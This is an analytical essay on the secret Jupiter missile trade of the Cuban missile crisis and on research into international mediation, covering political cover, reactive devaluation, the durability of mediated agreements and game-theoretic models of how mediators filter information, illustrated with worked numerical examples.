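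Officials had Cuba in mind when they considered Vietnam. Peter Rodman, writing in Commentary twenty years after the missile crisis, cited a November 1964 memorandum in which Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of planning, urged the same "determination and staying power" in Vietnam that the United States had shown in Cuba. Bill Moyers, a former Johnson aide, recalled an unspoken confidence that "the other people would fold", which he thought was perhaps left over from the missile crisis. Rodman concluded that Cuba was one element in officials' thinking but did not cause the war.

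Advisers who knew about the trade and advisers who did not gave much the same advice on Vietnam, so their advice does not show that the secret itself mattered. Bundy, who knew, recommended in February 1965 that the United States bomb North Vietnam in a campaign of "graduated and continuing reprisal", and McNamara, who also knew, helped develop the bombing plan. Maxwell Taylor, one of the advisers Kennedy had not told, favored "a measured, controlled sequence of actions". They shared the lesson that gradual military pressure works. That lesson rested on the blockade and troop movements of 1962, which were real and public, so learning about the Jupiters need not have changed it. The military historian Eliot Cohen, as reported by the United States Institute of Peace, traces Vietnam to hubris among the presidents' own aides, several of whom knew what Kennedy had traded.

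In a recording from February 1966, one of those aides, Bundy, told Johnson that the prospect of invasion had probably done more than anything else to settle the crisis, though he "couldn't prove it" (transcript in Coleman, 2015). He may well have believed this, and the Soviet records are compatible with it, since Khrushchev seems to have decided to withdraw before he heard about the American promise. But Johnson was still using that crisis as a guide in planning a war, and Bundy did not mention the trade in this exchange.

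That same month, two critics of Johnson's policy used the official story of the Cuban missile crisis to argue for compromise rather than firmness. Senator J. William Fulbright pointed out that the Soviet Union's retreat had embarrassed it for perhaps a week, and that within a month people were complimenting it for keeping the peace. Robert Kennedy credited his brother with avoiding humiliating the adversary. Rodman, however, knew about the Jupiter promise and still thought the United States should have pressed Cuba harder.

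Holland's claim is narrower than Gelb's. He doubts that the truth would have changed Johnson's mind in February 1965. By early 1966, when the bombing was plainly failing, he thinks it might have made Johnson readier to seek a face-saving settlement, though he grants that it might not have changed Johnson's decisions much. This is the most plausible version of the argument, because Johnson lacked an example of a president making a concession and getting away with it. But Johnson seldom mentioned the missile crisis on his tapes, and Holland cites no case where Johnson refused a settlement because Kennedy had supposedly conceded nothing.

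Peters also thinks voters took "Don't blink" as the message of Cuba, and that this had a lot to do with their support for the war in 1964 and 1965, but he offers no polling to show it. The damage to scholarship is easier to document. According to Kornbluh, Allison's influential book on the crisis, *Essence of Decision*, based its models on memoirs that left out the trade.

### Could anyone judge the bargain?

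Americans voted in congressional elections nine days after the Cuban missile crisis ended, without knowing what their president had promised. They might have approved of the concession, but they had no chance to decide. Khrushchev knew more about American policy than they did. Similarly, Cambodians and Vietnamese later knew what the United States was doing in Cambodia, but the American public did not learn of it until 1973, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

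The six aides answered this objection in Time. They wrote that if the promise had become public during the crisis, people would have misread it as a concession "granted in fear at the expense of an ally". They added that the president had full authority to remove the missiles and had promised nothing that needed the approval of Congress. They concluded that, as a general rule, a secret assurance is justified if the government can keep its word and if no other course can avoid grave damage to the country's legitimate interests.

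Kennedy kept his word, though he needed Turkey's consent. It is less clear that he had no other choice. He and Rusk had quietly prepared for the UN secretary-general to propose a public trade if the private offer failed, so they must have thought an open trade tolerable in some form. The rule also leaves the decision to the officials who benefit from the secrecy. And it fits the promise much better than what followed, since a need for silence in October 1962 could hardly justify smearing Stevenson in December or cutting the diary years after the missiles had gone.

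The aides noted that the allies had agreed to the withdrawal. But Turkey agreed without knowing that the United States had already promised Moscow the withdrawal, so it could not ask for better terms.

### Enforcement and trust

The aides conceded that the promise never became a formal commitment of the United States government. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down seven months before Kennedy's assassination. If the removal had stalled until then, the decision would have passed to Johnson, who did not know about the promise. Bundy, Rusk or McNamara could have told him, but if they had not, Khrushchev would have had no American document to show him. A written promise can fail too. The public settlement provided for UN inspection in Cuba, and when Castro refused it, the United States accepted aerial photographs instead, but everyone could at least see that a term had not been met.

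Secrecy can also affect how far an opponent trusts a government's friendly behavior. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) models a state that may be friendly or hostile. A hostile state would like to look cooperative while it prepares to exploit the other side, but its officials must talk to one another to plan, and outsiders may find out and punish it. It can reduce that risk by monitoring its officials and restricting what they tell one another, but this makes its policies worse. Because a hostile state faces this drawback when it tries to look friendly, friendly behavior is some evidence that a state is friendly, even when the behavior itself involves no sacrifice. The paper illustrates the argument with Germany's efforts to reassure other powers in July 1914.

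Finding no hostile plans is more reassuring when such plans are hard to hide. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival thinks a government is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and that hostile plans would come to light 80 percent of the time. If none come to light, the chance that the government is friendly rises from 50 percent to 50/(50 + 10), or about 83 percent. If hostile plans would come to light only 20 percent of the time, that chance rises only to 50/(50 + 40), or about 56 percent.

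The model is about hidden hostility, whereas the Jupiter promise was a concession that Moscow knew about but others did not. Still, a government that can hide a missile trade from its own vice president can probably hide other things from Moscow. If so, its success at hiding concessions makes its ordinary good behavior less reassuring.

### Exposure and delayed disclosure

Robert Kennedy feared that a written record could ruin his career, but he and his brother were both dead before the trade became known, so we can't tell how much exposure would have harmed them. Their case still shows how a cover-up makes exposure more damaging. Exposure in late December 1962 would have revealed the trade, the false accounts to three former presidents and the attack on Stevenson all at once.

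The risk of exposure also builds over time. Suppose a leader would lose 20 points by conceding openly and 60 if caught concealing it, and has six years left in office. If the secret has a 5 percent chance of coming out each year, the chance of exposure over six years is about 26 percent and the expected loss is about 16 points, so secrecy is the better choice. At 10 percent a year, the chance is about 47 percent and the expected loss is about 28 points, so conceding openly is better.

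As a compromise, the parties can agree at the outset to publish the deal after a fixed delay. Officials who expected the truth to come out would have less reason to invent a story or blame a colleague, and later leaders would get an accurate account. The right delay is hard to choose. A two-year delay would have revealed the Jupiter trade in October 1964, in time for the decisions on Vietnam but days before an election that Kennedy expected to fight. A ten-year delay would have protected him through a second term, but the truth would have come out far too late to inform Johnson's decisions on Vietnam. Neither delay would have helped Khrushchev much, since his colleagues deposed him in October 1964.

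A government could disclose a secret concession to different audiences at different times. Kennedy's aides could have briefed Johnson privately when he took office in November 1963, at little risk to the country's reputation, and left publication until the people who had made the deal were out of politics. A known rule of delayed disclosure would weaken the secrecy somewhat, because rivals who expected hidden concessions to become public in ten years would take today's public refusals less seriously. The parties would also have to write the deal down and leave the record with someone who could not alter it, whereas Robert Kennedy refused to keep even a letter.

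## Can a mediator take the blame for a concession?

President Kennedy's fallback in October 1962 was a public trade that the UN secretary-general would propose. Kennedy would then have seemed to be accepting a suggestion from the United Nations instead of a demand from Moscow. He never used the plan, so nobody knows how well it would have protected him.

In 1954 the economist Clark Kerr listed "assistance in the graceful retreat" among a labor mediator's main contributions to a dispute, according to *The Impact of Alternative Modes of Third Party Intervention* (Bigoness, 1974). But a mediator can only recommend terms, which either side may refuse, so a leader who accepts them has still made a choice. How much blame the mediator can take depends on how observers interpret that choice.

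### What accepting a proposal reveals

When a party concedes unprompted, observers can easily conclude that it could not hold out. If it accepts a mediator's proposal instead, they can also suppose that it may think the terms fair or may not want to offend the mediator. Firm parties therefore accept such proposals more often than they would volunteer the same terms, so acceptance is less of a sign of weakness than an unprompted concession.

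Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose a rival thinks a party is equally likely to be weak or firm. In direct talks, 80 percent of weak parties and 20 percent of firm ones would make a certain concession, so seeing it raises the rival's estimate that the party is weak from 50 to 80 percent. If a mediator proposes the same concession, 90 percent of weak parties and 60 percent of firm ones accept. The estimate then rises only to 90/(90 + 60), or 60 percent, so the increase is a third as large. If the reputational penalty shrinks in proportion, each side's penalty falls from the 20 points in the opening example to about 7. The two penalties then total about 13, less than the combined fighting costs of 30, so the two sides can settle.

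This cover disappears if firm parties usually turn mediators down, because accepting then makes a party look weak. It may also disappear if people learn that the leader arranged the proposal. Kennedy's plan ran that risk because the proposal was his own.

### The halfway proposal

In 1970, Pruitt and Johnson tested how 96 undergraduates responded when a mediator suggested a settlement halfway between the two negotiators' current positions. The students made substantial concessions after the suggestion. They also conceded more when the experiment put them under greater time pressure and when it had the other negotiator move faster towards agreement.

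The concessions alone are weak evidence that the mediator saved anyone's face, because a midpoint is also an obvious place for two people to agree. The better evidence is that negotiators felt less weak about conceding. The relief was greatest for those most torn about whether to concede, who are the people a mediator most needs to persuade. But how negotiators felt about themselves doesn't show what other people thought of them, which is what their reputation depends on.

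Podell and Knapp (1969), in *The effect of mediation on the perceived firmness of the opponent*, looked at the question from the opponent's side. Bigoness lists their experiment and Pruitt and Johnson's as the ones in which mediation improved bargaining. We would expect that improvement if a mediated concession does not encourage the opponent to hold out for more, but a sensible suggestion from the mediator could also improve the result without changing how firm either side looks.

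### Why people with the most face to save might wait

Johnson and Tullar (1972), in *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior*, found a result that seems to contradict the claim. They compared four arrangements: a mediator's nonbinding suggestion, an arbitrator's binding decision, a third party who would pick the better of the bargainers' own proposals, and no third party. They gave some bargainers a strong need to save face and others a weak one. Those with a strong need were more conciliatory when they expected nobody to intervene, which is the opposite of what should happen if third parties save face. Among those with a weak need, the ones who expected arbitration were the most likely to agree.

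Bigoness found something similar two years later in simulated contract talks between a union and management. Pairs who expected no third party settled 11 contracts. Pairs who expected a mediator settled only 2 of 20 before the mediator stepped in, compared with 7 of 20 for pairs facing voluntary arbitration and 10 of 20 for pairs facing compulsory arbitration. When the conflict was severe, pairs with no third party also had the fewest unresolved issues and earned the most.

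These results concern what people do while they expect a third party, whereas Pruitt and Johnson measured what people did after the third party had spoken. The findings could both hold if bargainers who expect a mediator to take the blame for a concession wait for the mediator's proposal before conceding. Johnson and Tullar's result would then be a side effect of the mediator's ability to take the blame. In the example above, a bargainer with a lot of face to save loses 20 points of reputation by conceding now but only 7 by conceding after the proposal, so waiting saves 13 points. A bargainer who doesn't care about looking weak gains nothing by waiting.

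A mediator who is likely to split the difference gives both sides another reason to delay concessions. If both demand 70 of the 100 points, the midpoint gives each 50. A side that lowers its demand to 60 before the mediator arrives gets only 45. This may help explain why so few of Bigoness's pairs settled early, but it can't explain why the need to save face made a difference.

A less favorable explanation is that bargainers also want to look firm in front of the mediator, which would make early concessions more embarrassing. Bigoness's pairs exchanged fewer offers when they expected a mediator than in any other condition, but they could have been waiting for the mediator or trying to look firm. A mediator's proposal can make it easier to concede once it has been made, but the prospect of one may discourage people from conceding before then. Mediators might do better if they kept the parties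 unsure whether a proposal was coming.

### When the opponent's name spoils an offer

A mediator can also help the party that receives an offer. People tend to think less of a proposal when they learn that their opponent made it, an effect called reactive devaluation. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, treats it as a barrier to settlement. If a party values an offer of 50 points at only 40 because of who made it, this hinders a deal exactly as much as a 10-point increase in that party's reputational penalty would.

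In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) studied the effect in a conflict that mattered to the participants. Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both thought less of a Palestinian peace plan when the researchers attributed it to the other side. Arabs and hawkish Jews, but not dovish Jews, also judged a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government to be relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries.

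A mediator who puts forward the same terms may remove the opponent's name from them. But the hawks in this study also marked down a proposal from their own country's government, so distrust is not limited to foreign opponents. A faction would probably react the same way to a proposal from a mediator it considers partisan. The mediator also has to conceal who wrote the terms, which is one reason mediators hear each side separately and filter what they pass on.

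### Do governments seek mediators for cover?

Beardsley (2010), in *Pain, pressure and political cover*, looked for the same motive in international crises since the First World War, where leaders, unlike students in a laboratory, can have voters to answer to. Beardsley argues that a leader facing unwelcome terms may want a mediator either to obscure who was responsible for a disappointing outcome or to signal to the public that compromise was prudent. If so, mediation should be more common where seeking peace could do a leader more political harm at home.

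Mediation was more likely when leaders could face audience costs at home for seeking peace, and when the parties were more inclined to make concessions. It was also more common in costlier conflicts, but in the costliest ones states seemed to need less cover for conceding. This matches the condition in the opening section that leaders can concede openly when fighting is costly enough.

The study explains when mediators get involved, but not whether they succeed in taking the blame, since leaders may expect cover and not get it. Mediators also encourage concessions in other ways. *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation* (Buzard and Horne 2024) models parties that hold back useful concessions because they fear an opponent will later use them against the side that made them. The mediator in the model guarantees that each side delivers the concessions it promised, but does not hide whose idea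 they were. *Third-Party Conflict Management and the Willingness to Make Concessions* (Beardsley and Lo 2014) argues that third parties help with both this fear and the need for political cover, but that mediators help much less than courts and arbitrators, whose rulings are binding. A leader who was free to reject a mediator's proposal can hardly claim that he had to accept it.

### Does mediated peace last?

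Mediation seems to work better at first than later. *Agreement without peace?* (Beardsley 2008) examined crises from 1918 to 2001. According to Pospieszna and Schneider's (2011) summary, it found that mediation made formal agreements more likely and lowered the risk of renewed conflict for the first few years, but that in the long run peace was more likely to break down after mediation than without it. *The mediation dilemma*, also by Beardsley, extends the argument with two data sets and cases from Theodore Roosevelt's mediation between Russia and Japan in 1905 to the 2005 peace agreement in Aceh, Indonesia. The parties may formally agree to concessions they cannot sustain.

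Political cover could cause some of this decline. Blaming the mediator for an agreement helps a leader sign it, but it gives the public no reason to value the agreement, and so little reason to object if he or a successor later wants to break it. A leader who had defended the terms as his own would look foolish if he abandoned them.

Beardsley puts more weight on pressure from mediators, who can threaten the parties or reward them if they have leverage. *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (Beardsley, 2013) notes that leaders may need such pressure to shield them from a backlash over unpopular concessions. This makes sense, since a leader who gives in to a great power's threats reveals less about their resolve towards the original opponent than one who accepts a polite suggestion. But the incentives created by this pressure fade with the mediator's attention. Suppose a settlement is worth 40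 points to a party, fighting is worth 45, and the mediator adds aid worth 10 to the settlement. The party keeps the peace while the aid lasts and has reason to fight when it stops. The mediators who can provide the best cover may therefore produce the agreements that depend most on their staying involved.

Beardsley's starkest example is Rwanda. Outside governments heavily pressured the parties to the civil war to sign the Arusha Accords in 1993 and promised a peacekeeping force. The mediators became less involved after the signing, and the force was weak and slow to arrive. Extremist Hutu militias, whom the negotiators had deliberately left out of the peace process, took advantage of this to establish their dominance before the genocide of 1994. The case shows the danger of an agreement that depends on an outside guarantee, but it offers little evidence on whether mediators can give leaders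 political cover, since whom the leaders blamed for the terms did not cause the failure.

### Harder cases, or a different way of counting

Mediated agreements might also fail more often because mediators take on worse disputes. Gartner and Bercovitch (2006), in *Overcoming obstacles to peace*, analyzed more than 1,400 settlements and found that mediators got the tough cases, which tend to produce short-lived agreements whoever negotiates them. Mediation itself made agreements more durable by helping to resolve the underlying issues, but mediated agreements were still more likely to be short-lived overall, except when they involved nonstate actors such as rebel groups. If this is right, the disputes explain the poor record, and a leader who refused a mediator would have done no better.

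Beardsley's earlier work complicates that defense. *Politics by Means Other than War* (2006) found that mediation tends to happen when the bargaining problems are manageable enough for success to be likely, or when the parties have "devious" reasons for accepting it, such as stalling. Mediators who take on manageable disputes look more effective than they are. President Jimmy Carter received much of the credit for the peace between Egypt and Israel that followed his mediation at Camp David in 1978, but the two countries had already fought five wars and learned how destructive they were, and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had gone to Jerusalem the year before. Stalling makes mediators look less effective, because a party that signs only to gain time will break the agreement whatever the mediator does.

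Some of the apparent decline may come from how researchers count. They can measure either the risk that peace breaks down in a given year, if it has lasted until then, or the share of settlements that still hold. Suppose that unmediated settlements fail at 10 percent a year, while mediated ones fail at 2 percent a year for five years and 12 percent a year after that. From the sixth year on, a surviving mediated settlement is more likely to fail in a given year than a surviving unmediated one. Yet after ten years about 48 percent of the mediated settlements still hold, against 35 percent of the others, and the mediated group doesn't fall behind until the twenty-fourth year.

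Ruhe and Volg (2021), in *Sticks and carrots for peace*, reexamined interstate crises by measuring the share still at peace over time. Crises in which the mediator used threats and rewards stayed settled substantially more often than crises without mediation, although the advantage weakened and was no longer statistically significant after several years. Lighter mediation had no apparent relation to stability. Beardsley (2021), in *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, accepts that this method clarifies the choice facing policymakers, and that lighter mediation did less for stability than he had first reported. He maintains that changes in the yearly risk of peace breaking down are a key test of his theory, and that almost all of his original conclusions still hold.

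The share of settlements that survive is the more useful figure for a leader deciding whether to accept a mediator. By that measure, the benefit of heavy-handed mediation seems to fade over time without leaving the parties worse off. Neither side of this exchange distinguished agreements that leaders blamed on the mediator from agreements they defended as their own. The Aceh agreement suggests why that difference could matter. Its mediator, former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, had no means of pressuring or paying the Indonesian government or the rebels. Beardsley credits the 2004 tsunami and the army's gains with creating the momentum for peace, and says Ahtisaari helped turn it into an agreement with concessions on both sides. Because Ahtisaari had nothing to threaten them with, neither side could easily say that he had forced it to sign.

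## Can a mediator prevent a fight by passing on only part of what each side says?

A mediator can filter communication by meeting each side alone, hearing things that the two would not tell each other, and choosing how much to pass on. A side that admits weakness to its opponent can expect a bigger demand. A strong side can't prove its strength by asserting it, because a weak one would assert the same. Each side therefore keeps its secret, and some disputes end in fights that both would have avoided if they had known the truth. Henry Kissinger held separate, confidential meetings in the Middle East in the early 1970s, a practice that became known as shuttle diplomacy.

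In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) studied a mediator who can only filter information and has no money, army, intelligence service or power to impose terms. They found that a well-chosen rule for what to pass on can prevent fights that simple direct talks would not, and that it prevents as many as an arbitrator with binding powers could.

### Two sides with a secret each

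In the model, two sides dispute a pie of size 1. If they fight, the pie shrinks to θ, which is less than 1. Each side is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength, but both know q, the chance that a given side is strong. If the sides are equally strong, each expects half of what is left after a war. A strong side fighting a weak one expects more than half of the original pie, so it would refuse an even split if it knew its opponent was weak.

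Each side privately tells the mediator that it is "strong" or "weak", and it may lie. The mediator then proposes a division or walks away. If the mediator walks away or either side refuses the proposal, the two sides fight. Both sides know in advance the rule the mediator will follow, and the mediator sticks to it.

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) works out the best rule for a mediator in a simple case. War shrinks the pie from 1 to 0.7, and half of all sides are strong. Evenly matched sides get 0.35 each from a war, while a strong side takes the whole 0.7 from a weak one. A strong side that knows nothing about its opponent therefore expects ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.35 = 0.525 from fighting, slightly more than the 0.5 it would get from an even split. If the mediator always proposed an even split, strong sides would refuse, and the only disputes to settle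 would be those between two weak sides, which make up one in four.

The best rule does much better:

| Reports | How often | What the mediator does |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 1/4 | Proposes 0.5 each |
| One strong, one weak | 1/2 | Proposes 0.7 for the strong side and 0.3 for the weak one with chance 5/8; otherwise proposes 0.5 each |
| Both strong | 1/4 | Proposes 0.5 each with chance 1/2; otherwise walks away |

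If both sides report honestly and accept what the mediator proposes, they fight only when both are strong and the mediator walks away. The chance of that is ¼ × ½ = 1/8, so the chance of peace is 7/8.

### Why the mediator must sometimes walk away

The mediator leaves two strong sides to fight because the threat of walking away deters weak sides from pretending to be strong. It does this even though it knows that both sides are strong and that each would rather have 0.5 than the 0.35 it will get from the war.

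A weak side that admits its weakness gets 0.5 if its opponent is also weak. If its opponent is strong, it gets 0.3 with chance 5/8 and 0.5 with chance 3/8, which averages 0.375. Overall it expects

½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.375 = 0.4375.

If it claims to be strong, it does better against a weak opponent, averaging 5/8 × 0.7 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.625. Against a strong opponent, it gets 0.5 half the time and a ruinous war the other half, for an average of 0.25. Overall it expects

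½ × 0.625 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.4375.

A weak side does equally well by lying or telling the truth, so it has no reason to lie. If the mediator never walked away, lying would bring a weak side 0.5625, so every weak side would claim to be strong and the mediator would learn nothing from their reports. The mediator can learn who is weak only by allowing some wars between strong sides.

### Why the mediator must sometimes hide a weakness

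A strong side that receives a proposal of 0.5 can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. The chance that its opponent is strong and the mediator proposes an even split is ½ × ½ = 1/4. The chance that its opponent is weak and the mediator proposes the same thing is ½ × 3/8 = 3/16. The strong side therefore puts the probability of a strong opponent at (1/4)/(1/4 + 3/16) = 4/7. Its expected return from fighting is

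4/7 × 0.35 + 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.5,

exactly what the mediator has proposed. It has nothing to gain from a war, so it can accept. If it knew that its opponent was weak, it would fight for 0.7.

The mediator could avoid this concealment by always giving a strong side 0.7 against a weak one. But weak sides would then be more tempted to pose as strong. To deter them, the mediator would have to walk away four times in five, rather than one in two, when both sides are strong. The chance of peace would fall from 87.5 percent to 80 percent.

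Concealment also explains why the power to enforce a settlement adds nothing here. An arbitrator whose decisions bind would award a strong side 0.625 against a weak one. A strong side free to refuse would do so, because it would learn from the award that its opponent is weak and that it could get 0.7 by fighting. The mediator instead uses a lottery between 0.7 and 0.5 with the same average, and the strong side is willing to accept either result once it sees it. Hörner and colleagues prove that mediation matches arbitration throughout their model. The result covers only the handling of secrets, and a leader may still find a binding ruling easier to defend at home.

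Concealment helps only when strong sides are neither too common nor too rare. If fighting shrinks the pie to 0.7 of its size, concealment helps when between 40 and about 57 percent of sides are strong. Above that range, a strong side is so likely to meet another that it will accept an even split without a mediator's help. Below it, a strong side that receives an even split will suspect a weak opponent and fight, so the mediator's best rule is to hide nothing. If only a third of sides are strong, that rule brings peace in about 78 percent of disputes. This is less than when half are strong, because a side gains more by bluffing when most opponents are weak, and the mediator must walk away more often to deter it.

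### The laboratory test

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila ran the game in 12 sessions of 12 people each, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. After some practice, each participant played 20 rounds in which the two sides exchanged messages directly and 20 rounds in which they reported to a computer, with a new anonymous partner each time. The computer followed the best rule, which everyone could see on a screen throughout. Half of the players were strong in six of the sessions, as in the example above, and a third were strong in the other six.

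Confidentiality made people more honest. Where half the players were strong, weak players admitted their weakness in 31 percent of direct messages and 57 percent of reports to the computer. But players avoided a fight no more often when they used the computer (55 percent of rounds) than when they talked directly (57 percent). Both rates are far below the 87.5 percent in the theory.

There were two main causes. Weak players who still lied made the computer walk away more often than it would have if everyone had been honest. And strong players who had reported honestly refused more than a third of the even splits the computer proposed, although the scheme depended on them accepting.

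### Why a few lies do so much damage

Under the best rule, a strong side offered an even split expects to do equally well by accepting or fighting, so there is no margin for error. If one weak side in ten claims to be strong, an even split becomes slightly more likely to mean that the opponent is weak. The strong side's expected return from fighting then rises from 0.5 to about 0.503, which is enough to make it refuse.

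Other strong sides can make the same calculation, so each has more reason to refuse. If a strong opponent will refuse anyway, accepting 0.5 can secure peace only with a weak opponent, the kind a strong side would rather fight. If strong sides expect one another to refuse, they should all refuse. In this example, the lies alone would lower the chance of peace from 87.5 to about 85 percent, but the resulting refusals lower it to about 53 percent. Strong sides might refuse even when everyone is honest, just because each expects the others to.

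In the experiment, strong players accepted just under 60 percent of even splits, although the theory implied that they should accept none once others were lying. Casella and colleagues found little support for the idea that a dislike of risk explained this. They think it more likely that people were careless about choices that made little difference to their earnings. Of the strong players, 93 percent earned within 5 percent of what they could have earned by responding perfectly to the others. Mistakes that barely reduce an individual's earnings can still cause many more fights, and people have little incentive to correct them.

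One remedy is to design a rule with some slack, so that honest players clearly gain by accepting. A rule under which the mediator hides nothing leaves plenty of slack for a strong side offered an even split. Even if one weak side in ten lied, fighting would bring the strong side only about 0.38. But the sessions in which a third of players were strong already used such a rule, and they did no better. Weak players' honesty rose from 30 percent in direct talks to 64 percent with the computer, while peace went from 49 to 46 percent, not a significant change. Nearly a third of strong players' reports in those sessions were untruthful, and strong players usually refused the even splits that followed. A strong player loses nothing by doing this, since it gets 0.7 from a weak opponent whether they settle or fight. A better rule would have to give strong sides a reason to prefer getting the 0.7 peacefully.

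### Would a real mediator walk away?

The computer let strong pairs fight because it was programmed to. A human mediator who wants peace will be tempted to make one more proposal, and if the parties expect that, weak sides can bluff safely. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) raised this objection to earlier models of the same kind, arguing that a mediator who has learned enough to prevent a war can't credibly promise to let it happen.

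Hörner and colleagues reply that mediators and disputants recognize the value of a mediator being able to quit, but they concede that mediation may do no better than direct talks if mediators cannot commit to quitting. A professional who handles many disputes has the best chance of making that commitment, because a reputation for leaving when talks fail matters more to them than any one settlement.

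Casella's participants also took turns as mediators, with no fixed rule to follow and no lasting reputation. To give them some reason to walk away, the experimenters paid a mediator 60 points for a successful proposal, 40 for walking away and 20 for a proposal that a player refused. When half the players were strong and both sides claimed to be strong, human mediators walked away 36 percent of the time, compared with the computer's 50 percent. Weak players were honest with them only 38 percent of the time, and the peace rate fell to 50 percent. The mediators were untrained students, so we can learn little about professionals from this, but we would expect both the mediators' leniency and the weak players' bluffing from the theory.

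### When the secret is the cost of fighting

Fey and Ramsay reached the opposite conclusion about filtering in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (2010). In their model, each side knows who is likely to win a war but not how much the other would suffer from it.

In one example, a country makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share of a prize worth 1. War would cost it 0.1, and would cost its opponent either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. Only the opponent knows which. Suppose the country making the demand has a 40 percent chance of winning a war. Its opponent then expects 0.5 from war if its cost is low and 0.1 if its cost is high. Either kind of opponent will accept a demand for 0.5. Only a high-cost opponent will accept a demand for 0.9. A low-cost opponent will fight instead, and the country expects 0.3 from war. Demanding 0.9 therefore brings ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3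 = 0.6 on average, which is more than 0.5, so the country demands 0.9 and half the time there is a war.

Now a mediator asks the opponent about its cost. If the mediator will pass the answer on, a high-cost opponent gets 0.1 by telling the truth and 0.5 by claiming its cost is low, so it lies. If the mediator will keep the answer secret, the opponent can safely be honest, but the other country learns nothing and still demands 0.9.

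Fey and Ramsay prove that more elaborate filtering doesn't help either, whatever the mediator wants and however many meetings there are. Direct talks can produce any outcome that a mediator can. Their proof replaces the mediator with a lottery that the two sides run themselves. Each side simultaneously announces its costs and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two random numbers, drop any whole part and use the remaining fraction to draw the outcome that the mediator would have chosen. Neither side can rig the draw as long as the other picks its number at random. Neither gains by departing from the result, because they fight if either does.

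In the model of Hörner and colleagues, the two sides can't replace the mediator by telling each other directly how strong they are. A strong side that hears its opponent admit weakness learns that it would get 0.7 from a war, so it will no longer accept 0.5. In Fey and Ramsay's model, learning the opponent's cost of fighting doesn't change what a side would get from a war, so hiding that cost doesn't help a mediator.

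A reputational deadlock is about resolve, which seems closer to the kind of secret in Fey and Ramsay's model. Hörner and his coauthors suggest that the hidden trait in their own model could be resolve as well as military strength. This makes sense if one side's stubbornness changes what the other can win. In a strike, for example, an employer gains less by holding out against a union that can last for months. If stubbornness affects only how much a side is willing to suffer, filtering is much less likely to help.

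Fey and Ramsay also reanalyzed a data set of 688 disputes between 1937 and the mid-1980s and found that mediators who only carried information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. They cite a 2008 study by Burcu Savun, who measured how much mediators were likely to know from their embassies, trade and alliances. The predicted chance of success was about 1 percent for mediators with no such ties and 40 percent for those with the most. This fits the theory, but countries with many embassies, trading partners and allies can also offer and threaten more, so their knowledge may not explain the difference.

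The experimental evidence on mediators who only relay messages is mixed. In a 2003 study by Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 212 students at the University of Maryland acted out a border crisis between Ecuador and Peru. Mediators who only relayed messages didn't shorten the crisis or improve its outcome for the players, while mediators who could also offer aid or threaten sanctions did both. But pairs with either kind of mediator reached agreement more often than pairs with none, which suggests that relaying messages has some effect.

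### When a mediator on your side is easier to believe

A mediator with independent information still has to persuade the parties that it is true. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate. He sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and Russian sources later recalled warning Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the difference to Russia's bias toward Serbia, which made its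 warning believable.

A neutral mediator has a problem similar to Haig's. A mediator who cares only about peace will want to tell each side that its opponent is determined, because that encourages concessions. The parties know this, so they discount the warning.

An invented example shows how a mediator's bias can help. Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 1. The first side can offer its opponent 0.5, which is sure to be accepted, or 0.4, which a bluffing opponent will accept and a determined one will refuse. War would leave the first side with 0.35. The mediator has learned that the opponent is probably bluffing, with a 10 percent chance that it is determined. If the mediator says so, the first side will offer 0.4 and expect about 0.575, at a 10 percent risk of war. A neutral mediator would rather claim that the opponent is determined, so that the first side offers 0.5 and there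 is no risk of war. A mediator who also wants the first side to do well may accept the risk for the extra 0.075, and so tell the truth. Because this mediator is willing to say when an opponent is bluffing, the first side can believe the mediator's warning that an opponent is determined.

A mediator can also be too biased to be useful. If it wants the side it favors to concede nothing, even when conceding is in that side's interest, it will hide real dangers from that side. Useful mediators may also be scarce because a friend of one side often knows little about the other.

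The two cases fit Kydd's argument but don't prove it. Milošević had endured more than two months of bombing when Chernomyrdin arrived, whereas Galtieri had yet to see whether Britain would fight. Kydd also cites a scholar who doubts that Russia still sided with Serbia by then, or that the threat of invasion mattered much. Fey and Ramsay point out that the argument depends on the mediator having an outside source of information, because a weak party won't admit its weakness to its opponent's friend if that friend will pass it on.

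### What later rivals would learn

In all of these models, mediation hides a side's weakness from its current opponent. None includes a future rival who watches the settlement and decides whether to make demands too. *Mediation in reputational bargaining* (Fanning 2019) comes closer. In its model, parties may pretend to be inflexible and simple mediation can help them agree, but reputation still matters only within a single negotiation.

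A settlement can show later rivals that a party is weak. Suppose the reports in the worked example stay secret but the result is public, and everyone has been honest. A party that accepts 0.3 then reveals that it is weak. Even an equal split raises an outsider's estimate that a given party is weak from 50 to 61 percent, because two strong sides often end up fighting instead. When the mediator walks away, outsiders learn that both sides are strong.

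This gives a weak side a new reason to lie. When only the pie was at stake, it did exactly as well by bluffing as by being honest. An honest weak side accepts 0.3 in 5 disputes out of 16, while one that bluffs never accepts 0.3 but fights a strong opponent and loses in 4 out of 16. Bluffing is therefore now the better choice, even if losing a war damages its reputation as much as accepting 0.3, and the bluffs would set off the refusals described above. The mediator could deter bluffing by walking away more often, which would mean more wars, or could try to keep the settlement terms as confidential as the reports.

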